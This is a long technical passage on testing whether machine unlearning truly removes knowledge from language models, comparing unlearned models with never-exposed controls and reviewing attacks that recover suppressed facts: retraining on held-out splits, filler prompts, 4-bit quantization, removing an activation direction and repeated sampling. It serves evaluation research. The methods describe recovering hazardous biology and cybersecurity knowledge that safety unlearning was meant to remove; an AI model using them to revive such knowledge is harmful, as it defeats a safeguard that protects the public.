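Suppose the matched control in the worked example had also reached 70%. The attack would then produce that score whether or not the facts were still in the weights, so the result wouldn't show whether unlearning had removed them. If an attack supplies every answer, even the original model, from which nothing has been removed, will tie with the control. The tester should try again with an attack that supplies less, for example by training for fewer steps or leaving out the answers to the scored questions.

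If both models stay near chance level, the attack supplied and recovered little knowledge. This is some evidence that the knowledge was removed, but a different attack might still recover it.

A tie may also be due to sampling error. With 200 questions and both models at 44%, the gap between them is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The original model scores 46 points above the control, so the tie is still compatible with a retained share of about a fifth.

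The unlearned model can also do worse than the control, as it did in one half of an experiment on image generators. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) removed the digit 1 from a model trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and male faces from a model trained on CelebA (celebrity photographs). For each dataset, they also trained a control from scratch on the retain set alone. They then ran the same relearning attack on every model, using 20 images from the forget set and 50 training steps. They measured the change in the share of generated images that showed the forgotten class, and divided it by the change in the control. A result of 1 means that the unlearned model recovered as much as the control.

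On MNIST, the six unlearning methods scored between 0.000 and 0.315, so the unlearned models produced far fewer 1s than the control after the same attack. On CelebA, the four methods tested scored between 1.329 and 1.529, so the unlearned models produced more male faces than a model that had never seen any. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the MNIST models had lost the digit and that the CelebA models still encoded the male faces.

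The MNIST conclusion goes too far. If unlearning had produced a model like the retrained one, the score would be close to 1. A score of 0.3 means that the model was harder to teach than one that had never seen a 1, so unlearning must have done something besides removal. Gradient ascent scored 0.000, but it had already wrecked the model's images, and a model that damaged may not learn much from 20 examples. Damage doesn't explain the scores of 0.27 to 0.29 for the researchers' own methods, which left the images about as good as the original model's. Those methods may have made the model resistant to drawing 1s, and some trace of the digit could still be there. Putting the retrained model through unlearning as a matched control would help. If it also became hard to teach, the resistance would be a side effect of the procedure.

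The CelebA result is better evidence, because the control received the same 20 images and recovered less. But each score comes from a single run, and each measurement used only 128 generated images. At that size, a share of around 30% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. All four CelebA scores are also divided by the same control result, so an unusually low result would have inflated all four. The agreement between the four methods is therefore weaker support than it looks, and a few more runs of the control would test the conclusion better than adding a fifth method.

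### Where to get a model that never saw the data

Retraining from scratch on the retain set gives the cleanest control, but unlearning was meant to avoid that expense. Researchers can afford to retrain small models. Mandal and Gottwald had no control for their largest image generator, which they tested on ImageNet, because training another would have been too expensive.

Even a perfect retraining run produces only one of the many models that could have come from the retain set. Goel and colleagues warn against treating that model as the right answer, since a developer could have used another architecture, learning rate or number of steps and the result would have been just as free of the forget set. Their extreme example is a network with random weights, which contains nothing from the forget set but would fail a test that requires similarity to the retrained model. Similar models can also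 behave differently. They prove that two simple networks can be arbitrarily close in weights and test error and still differ greatly in how they respond to adversarial inputs and how fairly they treat different groups.

This objection applies most strongly to tests that measure how far the unlearned model is from the retrained one. The four-model test measures only whether the unlearned model has more knowledge of the data than a never-exposed model can have, so differences in style or general ability don't count against the unlearned model. But the objection still partly applies, since two never-exposed models with different training may gain different amounts from the same attack. The control should therefore share the original model's architecture and training settings wherever possible, and several controls are better than one.

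A random network takes almost no compute to create and can't hold any facts. But it also can't understand text, so it will miss everything that a capable model infers from a prompt. A search may also fail on it for reasons unrelated to the facts, as AutoPrompt's zero showed. A high score from a random network is a serious warning that the attack supplies answers, but a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

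Another option is a model whose developers filtered the hazardous text out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They published the models, so a tester who works with this architecture and the biology questions in WMDP can use them without paying for the training. The compute contract for the project's training runs came to $476,000.

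They also applied circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning, to both kinds of model. Circuit breaking trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces the internal signals it used to. This gave them an unfiltered model, a filtered model and a version of each with circuit breaking, which is very close to the four-model design, although their aim was to compare defenses.

When they trained the models further on WikiText, a collection of text unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking on the unfiltered model quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. WikiText therefore didn't supply the biology, so the unfiltered model must have retained it despite the circuit breaking. Repaired damage can't explain much of the unfiltered model's recovery either, because repair could at best bring a model without the knowledge up to the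 level of an undamaged filtered model.

The researchers also used the control to identify a misleading gain from another attack, which adjusted the model's internal signals to produce right answers on 32 separate questions. It worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the test was multiple choice, but failed when they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. They suspect the attack had brought out general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Without the filtered models, a tester could easily have mistaken the higher score for recovered biology knowledge.

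Imperfect filtering can make the test understate or overstate retention. On documents with known labels, the keyword filter caught about 98% of the hazardous ones, so a little hazardous text probably got through. A control trained on some of the forget set will score too high, and the test will understate retention. The filter was also far too broad. Only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the pretraining documents. A control that lacks so much harmless biology may be worse at inferring answers or understanding the questions, and its low score would make the test overstate what the unlearned model retained.

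The filtered models also show that a model can score above chance on material it was never exposed to. They got about 40% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model. Some of these questions are easy to game, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46%. They removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the filtered models still got about 34%. An unlearned model with the same score would be 9 points above chance but no better than a model never trained on the subject.

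Using invented facts makes the control require much less compute. A model released before the facts were invented cannot have been trained on them, so the tester can make both versions from it. Training it on the forget set and the retain set gives the original model, and training it on the retain set alone gives the never-exposed model. Both runs are short, so the tester can repeat them with several random seeds. The main drawback is that a model may store facts from a short period of extra training differently from facts that appeared many times in its pretraining data, which could make the invented facts easier or harder to remove. A method that passes a test on invented authors could therefore still fail on real biology.

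Goel and colleagues use a similar idea for image classifiers. They swap the labels on some training images from two classes, so that some cats are labeled "dog" and some dogs "cat", and use the mislabeled images as the forget set. If the model still confuses the two classes in the way it learned from those images, the retain set can't be the source, because its labels are correct.

Invented facts work as a control only if a model can't guess some of them from the others. Feng and colleagues tested this with Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU's fictitious authors were invented. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors and then asked about others. Its accuracy on the others rose significantly, even though the training should have taught it nothing about them. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations between the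 authors' entries, though practice with the question format may account for part of the gain. Varnholt's birth year was drawn at random, so it has no such correlation with other entries. A tester can confirm this by checking that a never-exposed model's accuracy stays at 1% on the birth years it hasn't studied.

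## Scoring only facts the attacker never supplied

Random birth years also allow a different control. A tester can train the unlearned model on the other people's birth years and then ask for Ilse Varnholt's. A correct answer can't have come from the attack, because the attack neither contained nor hinted at it. The matched control measures how much knowledge an attack supplies, whereas this method tries to make that amount zero for the scored facts.

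The tester splits the forget set at random into two parts, T and V. The attacker may use the facts in T, and the tester scores the model only on the facts in V. For the hundred people in Varnholt's forget set, T might contain 80 and V 20. Suppose the attacked model gives the right year for 14 of the 20 people in V. A model that had never seen the list would probably get none of them right, so the unlearned model's weights must have held most of those years.

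### Retraining on T

Deeb and Roger call their version of this attack "retraining on T", or RTT. The developer first unlearns T and V together. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on T, and the tester questions it about V. Unlearning both together matters because the method then probably hides the facts in T and V in the same way. For example, if it taught the model to block any question about a birthday, training on eighty birthdays may remove the block for the other twenty.

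The split works only if T contains no information about V. Deeb and Roger require that someone who had all the other facts and the rest of the training data still couldn't realistically guess the missing one. This rules out both inference and re-teaching, so retention is the only remaining explanation for a high score.

They wanted datasets of unrelated facts that models had already learned in pretraining and that resembled what developers really want to remove. No dataset does well on all of these, so they used four:

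| Dataset | Contents | How the model learned it | Links between facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Some events may be connected |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into 10 broad categories | Pretraining | Few between categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | Reduced by filtering |
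| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Extra training by the researchers | None by design |

Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. T consisted of four parts, or 628 questions, and V was the fifth. For MMLU, whole categories went into T or V, and five other categories formed the retain set.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods. The first two were RMU and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The third trains the model on every wrong answer to a question as if it were true. The unlearning used plain sentences, such as a statement of when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, while the retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions. For the main results, the researchers kept only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain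 set by at most 5%.

RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the forget set substantially, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V back close to its original level for every method and dataset. On Years, accuracy on V was still high after retraining even when the researchers had made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, which is chance level. They also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

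### What the 88% measures

The finding that at least 88% of the accuracy returned uses a ratio that Deeb and Roger call the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

Dividing by the retrained original's score is a good choice, because both models then get the same practice with the question format.

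The ratio doesn't correct for guessing, however. If unlearning wiped every fact, the model would still get about 25% of four-option questions right. Against an original model at 70%, its recovery rate would be 36%, although it had recovered nothing. Subtracting chance level from both scores solves this:

$$\frac{25-25}{70-25}=0\%$$

This is the retained share from the previous section, with 25% in place of the matched control's score. Measuring the control's score is better, because retraining on T may raise the score of a model without the facts a little above 25%.

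The correction weakens the main finding but doesn't overturn it. If the original model scores 70% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 62%. The corrected share is then 81%, so the unlearned model still kept most of what the original could show. Sampling error matters about as much as the correction. Each accuracy is a mean over two choices of V, or 314 questions, and Deeb and Roger put its uncertainty at up to 5.5 points. If the errors are independent, the recovery rate for scores of 62% and 70% is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

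Failing to correct for chance matters much more when the unlearning method works. A model that recovers only a few points above chance can still have a recovery rate near 50%, which makes it look as if the unlearning half failed.

### A model that never saw the birthdays

Deeb and Roger tested whether the birthdays in T contain information about those in V by retraining a model that had never seen any of them. The highest accuracy they could get on V was 31.2%, which they took as confirmation that the birthdays share little information.

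A model that only guesses should get about 39 of the 157 questions right. It would get at least 49 right, which is 31.2%, about one time in twenty. But 31.2% was the best result found. The paper's usual search tried six learning rates and scored the model after each of six passes over T, which gives 36 opportunities to score well by chance. Those scores aren't independent, because they come from the same questions and often from successive stages of one run. Even so, the best of only six independent guessers would reach 49 about one time in four.

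The result is therefore compatible with guessing, but it can't rule out a leak that raises the score by a few points. If the 31.2% is a mean over two choices of V, as in the main experiments, luck is a less plausible explanation, because the chance of a single guesser averaging at least that high is below 1%. A better test would fix the learning rate and number of passes in advance and use more birthdays. With 1,000 questions, a score of 31.2% would be more than four standard errors above chance and would clearly show a leak.

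Choosing the best run also slightly breaks the rule that the attacker never uses V. The researchers chose the learning rate and the number of passes by their accuracy on V, which tends to raise the reported score. They did the same for the original model, so much of the effect should cancel in the recovery rate. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on a separate, third subset of the forget set.

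A more serious limitation is that only Random Birthdays had this check. Llama 3's training data already covered the events in Years and much of the material in the other two datasets, so its score after retraining on T would reflect both what T leaked and what the model had learned before. For the biology questions, a tester could now use the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues published. If retraining a filtered model on T raised its score on V, the rise would directly estimate what T supplies, though some of it could come from the small amount of hazardous text that got through the filter.

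### Hiding the birthdays on purpose

A tester also needs to know whether the attack can find knowledge the model definitely has. Retraining on T should work well against a general block on birthday questions, but a model might instead block the birthdays of particular people. Deeb and Roger built a model meant to block birthdays in this second way.

The researchers first trained only the lower half of Llama 3's layers on the birthdays, until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the upper half. Unlearning couldn't change the weights that had learned the birthdays, so the information remained and the upper layers could only hide it. To discourage the model from blocking all birthday answers, the researchers used other random birthdays as the retain set, so it had to keep answering about some people while failing on others.

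After unlearning, accuracy was 32% on the forget set and 72% on the retain set. Retraining on T raised the forget accuracy to 92%, far above the 31.2% from a model with no knowledge of the birthdays, so the attack can recover facts that remain in a model after unlearning.

It is less clear how selective the hiding was. Perfectly selective hiding would have barely affected answers on the retain set, but 28% of them were wrong. The upper layers had apparently learned something closer to a general tendency to withhold birthdays, which retraining on T can undo more easily. Deeb and Roger question how far the result applies to knowledge hidden in a less artificial way.

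### Names and titles missing from the training text

Working separately, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also retrained unlearned models on one part of the forget text and tested them for material found only in the other part. In one experiment, they taught Phi-1.5 about TOFU's fictitious authors, then used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of them. For each of the ten, they chose one book and removed every question that mentioned it. They then retrained the model on some of the remaining questions and checked whether it could name the missing book. After retraining on questions about one author's *Promise by the Seine*, the model again named *Le Petit Sultan*, another of the same author's books.

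They did the same with Harry Potter. The retraining text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model had to supply the name. On both datasets, the model produced the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover. Longer retraining didn't always help the attacker, and on TOFU the attack's success rate fell after 40 steps of retraining.

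Hu and colleagues assume that the retraining text contains no direct answer to any test question and is unlikely to be enough to answer one on its own. An answer could still be guessable under this assumption. To check it, they trained the ordinary Phi-1.5, which had no prior training on the authors, on the same text, and it named none of the missing books. The recovered titles are therefore good evidence of retention, especially since a title is much harder to guess than one option out of four. Hu and colleagues don't report such a check for Hermione's name, and one would be hard to interpret because the pretraining data of the Llama model they used almost certainly included text about her.

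Another experiment shows how a small leak can occur despite their assumption. The researchers trained a model to memorize eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn them, and retrained it on general facts about the main characters. One test passage broke off after "his best friends Ron and". The retraining text describes Harry's friendship with Ron and Hermione, so the next word was easy to infer. But the model then reproduced the remaining 17 words of the sentence exactly, which no list of facts about the characters could have supplied.

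Hu and colleagues tested whether retraining an unlearned model on one part of a memorized text brings back another part. Their model memorized lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair. It then unlearned the lists of male names and never produced the pair afterward. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the retrained model produced "Mark" in all 100 test prompts. The rate was 97% when the pair had appeared five times, 23% for three times, and zero for once. Retraining on "Anthony" could restore "Mark" because the model's weights still linked the two names.

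Random birthdays have no links to each other, so in tests that use them the attacker can succeed only by undoing some general block. Real facts often come in connected groups, and an attacker who knows one may be able to revive the rest. A method that passes on random facts could therefore still fail on connected ones. Switching the test to connected facts may not solve this, because the same connections may let a model work out V from T.

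An attack with public text faces the same difficulty. On WMDP, Hu and colleagues retrained models on general paragraphs related to 15 of the questions, after making sure that the text didn't directly answer any question in the test. For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, the kind of text made a large difference to multiple-choice accuracy:

| Retraining text | Accuracy on WMDP |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
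| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Related knowledge in German | 43.8% |
| Related knowledge in English | 47.8% |

Related text may work better because it revives hidden knowledge, or because it contains more information relevant to the answers. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. The original model had learned its biology in pretraining, so the researchers couldn't compare it with a version that had never seen the material, which makes their TOFU result better evidence.

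### When T gives away V

The main objection to splitting the forget set is that facts which look separate may share patterns. The evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section. They wrote 2,000 questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, ten for each author, and found that training Phi-1.5 on between 100 and 500 of them improved its answers to others. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the model had retained the facts.

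Feng and colleagues expected no improvement because they treated each question as being about a different person. But there are ten questions about each author, and they don't report keeping all ten on the same side of the split. If they chose the training questions at random, 100 of them would cover about 40% of the authors, and 500 would cover about 94%. A training question about an author's novels could then help with a held-out question about that author's genre. Some of the rise may therefore come from this overlap, which a tester can prevent by putting all the questions about an author in either T or V.

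Splitting by author wouldn't remove every pattern. GPT-4 invented the authors and may have relied on stereotypes. One is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and a model that learns from T that surnames match birthplaces can guess where he was born. The answers can also follow patterns, such as a few genres being much more common than the rest. The way people write wrong options can also give the right one away. In one of Deeb and Roger's questions, the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and the right answer is 1975. If the right year often falls in the middle, a model can learn from T to avoid the extremes and beat chance on V without knowing the dates.

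Zhong and colleagues' word-count classifier used the same kind of regularity to answer about a quarter of its test facts from other facts alone. Such a classifier is a useful first check because it takes little compute, but a language model will learn patterns that word counts miss. The full check is to train a never-exposed model on T and score it on V, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. If its score rises, the tester can train another copy on T after shuffling the answers among the people. That copy can still learn the format and which answers are common, but not which names go with which answers. If the model trained on the true answers gains more than this copy, the difference comes from patterns that link the people to their facts.

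Duplicates are easier to deal with. WMDP contains some questions twice, including one about a program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and others that differ only in wording. To make WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger used an OpenAI language model to turn each question and answer into a vector, then removed questions whose vectors were too similar to another's. They checked by hand that pairs just below the cutoff weren't about the same fact. The filter was deliberately strict, and most of the questions it removed were not duplicates. It kept only 785 of 3,260, which left only 157 for V.

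Similarity filters compare facts in pairs, so they miss facts that imply another only in combination, like the two that reveal Camila Flores's child in Wu and colleagues' test. Training a never-exposed model on T might reveal such a link.

Leaks usually make an unlearning method look worse than it is, because they help the attacked model answer questions about facts it no longer has. A low score on V is therefore still informative when T and V are somewhat related, but a high score needs the check. The leak would have to be very large to explain the 88% result. Deeb and Roger measured a leak of at most about 6 points on Random Birthdays.

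### Later results with held-out facts

Ordinary training is a useful comparison because it shows which unseen facts appear when nobody has tried to hide anything. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give the codes for terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for genes and cells. The code for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. They trained on 400 terms and tested 379 others that the model had got wrong beforehand. The model gave the right code for only 22 of the 379 (5.8%) at some point during 20 training passes.

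Before training, the researchers had sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right. Only about 40 of the unseen terms qualified, but nearly all the new correct answers came from them. After the researchers adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature, the model was about 14 times as likely to start answering these terms correctly at any given stage as it was for the other unseen terms, though the range of uncertainty was wide, from 4 to 43 times.

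This supports the reasoning behind the T/V split, since training on some codes brought out others mainly when the model already half knew them. The study involved no unlearning, and the number of successes was small. The study also shows that training can destroy the knowledge a tester is looking for. The model knew 43 of the codes at the start, including some in the training set, and got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. Terms outside the training set were affected more. Retraining an unlearned model on T can damage its knowledge of V in the same way, which is another reason to run the attack on the original model as well.

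JensUn, an unlearning method from *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), held up much better against held-out scoring than the methods Deeb and Roger tested. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set, using an objective that changes the model gently at first to limit damage to its other abilities. The researchers tested it on 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question. By this measure, the original model answered 76% of the questions and the unlearned model answered none.

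They then retrained the model on the forget questions from two topics and scored it on the other three. It answered 5% of these after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In a narrower test, they unlearned only the 20 Salem questions and retrained on 2, 5 or 10 of them. The model recovered at most one held-out answer. Questions about the same trials are probably related, which should have helped the attacker, so the low score is more impressive than it would be on unrelated facts.

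The result may still overstate what JensUn removed. The rise from 5% to 15% suggests that some knowledge remained and that a longer attack could recover more, although relevant background from the two training topics might explain a little of the rise. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the retain set, which covers the same five topics. A version with 200 steps of unlearning went from 0% to 23%, but one with 400 steps reached only 3%. Unless the retain set supplied the answers, the 200-step version still held some of them even though it had passed every rewording of every question. The case for removal would be stronger if the original model kept its knowledge of V through the same retraining.

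Researchers now also use the T/V split to compare new methods. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 80% of the forget set in T and 20% in V, using Years and a further filtered version of WMDP-Deduped. They found that a model's internal signals vary mostly along a few directions, that unlearning mainly changes those directions, and that retraining easily reverses the changes. Their method pushes the changes into the other directions.

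On the cybersecurity questions, the original Llama model scored 57.6%. Retraining on T raised the RMU version from 28.7% to 54.6%, which agrees well with Deeb and Roger's result. The best version of the new method, which also used an earlier technique for making unlearning last, rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%. The two ways of calculating recovery give very different impressions of these scores:

| Model | Score on V after retraining on T | Share of original score | Share after subtracting chance |
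|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% | 95% | 91% |
| Best new version | 31.6% | 55% | 20% |

The correction lowers the estimate of how much knowledge the new method left in place from more than half to about a fifth. The true figure may be lower still, since a model with no knowledge of the subject might also score a few points above 25% after training on T. Both columns use the original model's score without retraining, because Xiao and colleagues don't report its score with retraining.

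They also rank methods by how much the score rises during the attack, which can mislead when a model starts below chance. One rival version rose 17 points, from 20.2% to 37.2%, while the best version rose 5.7. Their final scores differ by only 5.6 points, and part of the rival's larger rise may just be a return to chance.

### Why a failed attack is weaker evidence

If retraining on T recovers V and T contains no information about V, the weights held the facts. A failure to recover V doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger expect their attack to miss facts that are hidden separately, for example by blocking each one in a different layer. Similarly, if the weights store each person's birth year plus a different random number, such as 71 for Varnholt, learning to unscramble eighty other people's years doesn't help recover hers.

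The attack may also be too weak. Deeb and Roger tried it on a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful further training fail. They searched many more learning rates and numbers of passes than usual, and eventually matched the accuracy they got by retraining the original model. A tester who stopped earlier could have reported that the knowledge was gone. Deeb and Roger formally define the developer's goal as minimizing accuracy on V under the strongest possible attack, but a real test covers only the attacks the tester tries.

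Skills cause a different problem. A model that learns from T how to multiply will also get better at the multiplication problems in V, whether or not it could multiply before unlearning. The same is true of programming, and Deeb and Roger say that their method can't test whether a model has lost such an ability. They removed WMDP questions that ask what a piece of code will output, because training on some of these questions would help a model answer the others. Testing only facts leaves out part of what makes a model dangerous, since someone doing hazardous work may also need help with troubleshooting. To test for a retained skill, the tester has to compare how quickly the unlearned model and a model without the skill improve with training.

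## Prompts, few-shot examples and interventions that carry no answer

Retraining on T gives the attacker most of the forget set. Other attacks use none of it: a tester can put irrelevant text before a question, round the model's weights, or simply ask many times. Some prompts contain part of the answer or all of it, and the more they contain, the less a right answer reveals about the weights. For Ilse Varnholt's birth year, one of a hundred equally likely years, the amounts are easy to calculate:

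| Attack | Information supplied | Expected score of a never-exposed model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text before the question, or rounded weights | 0 bits | 1% |
| The decade | 3.32 bits | 10% |
| Four answer options | 4.64 bits | 25% |
| 64 tries, with any right answer counting | up to 6 bits | 47% |
| The decade and four options | 6.38 bits on average | 87% |
| The year itself | 6.64 bits | 100% |

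An unlearned model has to beat the score in the last column before a tester can claim that its weights kept anything.

### Irrelevant text

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods by putting filler text before the biology questions in WMDP. The English filler was ten whimsical sentences about things like cats and campfires. The Latin filler was "lorem ipsum" dummy text, and the Hindi filler was several paragraphs about being only a placeholder.

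The Hindi filler reversed most of the drop in score caused by ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), an unlearning method. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% on the biology questions before unlearning and about 30% after ELM. Hindi filler raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%, while English and Latin filler raised it to about 39%.

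The filler can't have supplied the biology, because it contains none and was the same for all 1,273 questions, whose right answers vary between A, B, C and D. Jang and colleagues tried 17 kinds of prompt on this model. Picking the best of 17 scores would add only a couple of points by luck, but this score rose by 27. The model already answered with a valid letter about nine times in ten without the filler, so the filler did more than fix its format.

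Jang and colleagues didn't give the filler to a model that had never learned the biology, so some of the 57.3% could be guesswork. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on these questions. Even if a model without the biology scored 46%, the ELM model's retained share would be about 55%.

It isn't clear why Hindi worked best. Translating the question itself into Hindi left the score at 29%, so the language alone doesn't explain it. The Hindi passage probably splits into many more tokens than the other two, so its length may matter.

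RMU also resisted the same text, with a score of about 31% on Zephyr-7B, as did TAR, a method meant to make a model resist later training, with about 30% on a Llama 3 model. Jang and colleagues overstate these results when they describe both as robust knowledge removal. By retraining on T, Deeb and Roger had already recovered most of what RMU seemed to remove. Filler text is a weak attack, so failing to recover knowledge with it is only weak evidence of removal, though recovering knowledge this way is strong evidence that the model retained it.

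### Rounded weights

People often round a model's weights to save memory, which is called quantization. Rounding a weight $w$ to $N$ bits replaces it with the nearest of about $2^N$ evenly spaced values:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 5, rounding erases the change. At 8 bits, the step is about 1.6 and the two values become roughly 3.1 and 4.7, so the change survives.

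Most unlearning methods change the weights as little as they can, to protect the model's other abilities. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can therefore leave the unlearned model close to a rounded copy of the original. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter novels in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). They gave each model the start of a passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the real text. Their never-exposed model came from a base model whose training data didn't include the novels.

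| Model | Before rounding | After rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Never-exposed | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changes on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |

Before rounding, the models unlearned by the two methods with the penalty appeared to have no more knowledge of the text than the never-exposed model. Coarser rounding restored most of that knowledge, with retained shares of 86% and 80%. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, as expected from the arithmetic.

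This is clear evidence of retention, because the tester calculates the rounded weights from the unlearned weights alone, and no calculation can add information about the novels that its input lacked. Repaired damage can't explain the scores either, since the undamaged model that was never exposed to the novels scored only 13.6.

The method in the last row has a retained share of only 6% for the wording. But on questions about the books, the rounded model scored 33.7, compared with 24.1 for the never-exposed model and 36.8 for the original, which gives a retained share of about 76%. The model had apparently lost most of the wording but kept much of the story.

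Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that models unlearned with methods that protect the retain set kept 21% of the knowledge before 4-bit rounding and 83% after it. They seem to calculate such percentages by dividing by the original model's score, without subtracting the score of a never-exposed model. On questions about BBC news articles, the rounded original scored 54.4 and the rounded never-exposed model scored 36.0, so a model that never read the articles would count as having kept 66% of the knowledge. Correcting for this lowers the figure for gradient ascent with the penalty from 94% to 81%. The main finding still holds, but the reported percentages are too high.

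RMU had resisted filler text but not rounding, which raised an RMU model's score on the novels from 14.2 to 50.5. Zhang and colleagues then reduced the problem by making unlearning change selected parts of the model more strongly. One such model scored 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after, so the larger changes survive rounding, but a different attack might still recover the text.

Some rounding methods use sample text to decide how to round. Zhang and colleagues tried two such methods with general text and got similar results. If the sample included the forget set, the tester could no longer claim that rounding supplied nothing.

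### Removing an internal direction

Because RMU pushes activations in a fixed direction, a tester can try to undo it by removing a direction. At a chosen layer, the tester subtracts each activation's component along that direction. The LessWrong post that called RMU "mostly shallow" used this attack on Zephyr-7B. The direction it removed was the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous prompts.

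In one small replication on Llama 3 8B, the original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions. Removing a direction raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%. A version trained to give "I don't know" answers rose only from 34.9% to 42.1%, and a version unlearned with gradient difference showed no confirmed recovery. An NPO version rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, but its output was nonsense whatever the question, so the gain is hard to interpret.

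Random directions are an important control because any disturbance might disrupt the model's unlearned behavior or change which letters it prefers. In the replication, removing random directions had no significant effect, so the recovery depended on the particular direction removed.

However, random directions can't show where the information came from. The tester found the useful direction using the original model, which contains every answer. In Llama 3, a direction consists of 4,096 numbers, in principle enough to encode the answers to all 1,273 questions. I doubt that much information got in this way, because an average over many prompts is a very poor way to store answers, and subtracting the direction only removes something from the activations. But the risk grows with the amount the tester copies from the original model. If the tester replaces the unlearned model's activations with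 the original's on every question, the attack can import all the answers.

The right check is to repeat the attack on the matched control, again using the original model to find the direction. If the original model supplied the answers, the matched control's score should rise too. Randomly generated directions and rounding don't need this check.

### Asking many times

Testers usually let a model pick its most probable next token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Unlearning may make 1953 less probable than some other year without making it improbable. To find out, the tester can let the model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities and ask repeatedly. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ tries is

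$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose the unlearned model gives 1953 a probability of 5%, while a never-exposed model gives it 1%:

| Tries | Never-exposed model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 128 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | 100% |

The unlearned model clearly kept something, but reporting only its 99.9% would greatly exaggerate how much. With enough tries, any model that can guess will produce the right year. The baseline has to be a never-exposed model with the same number of tries and sampling settings. Four-option questions are even less suitable, since pure guessing gets at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time.

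Counting any right answer also gives the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. The tester uses the answer key to pick the right year out of 64 answers, which can supply up to $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. An attacker without the key would have only a list of candidates. It is fairer to score the model's most common answer. Over 500 tries, 1953 would come up about 25 times and, if the other years were equally likely, each of them would come up about five times, so the attacker could find the right year without the key.

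Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the effect of repeated sampling on TOFU. They sampled 200 answers per question and estimated the chance that $k$ of them would include a right one. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, their estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With three right answers out of 200, for example, the estimated chance of a right answer in 64 tries is 69%. This estimate varies less than sampling 64 answers once and checking them. Averaged over the questions, they found:

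| Model | 1 try | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never-exposed | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
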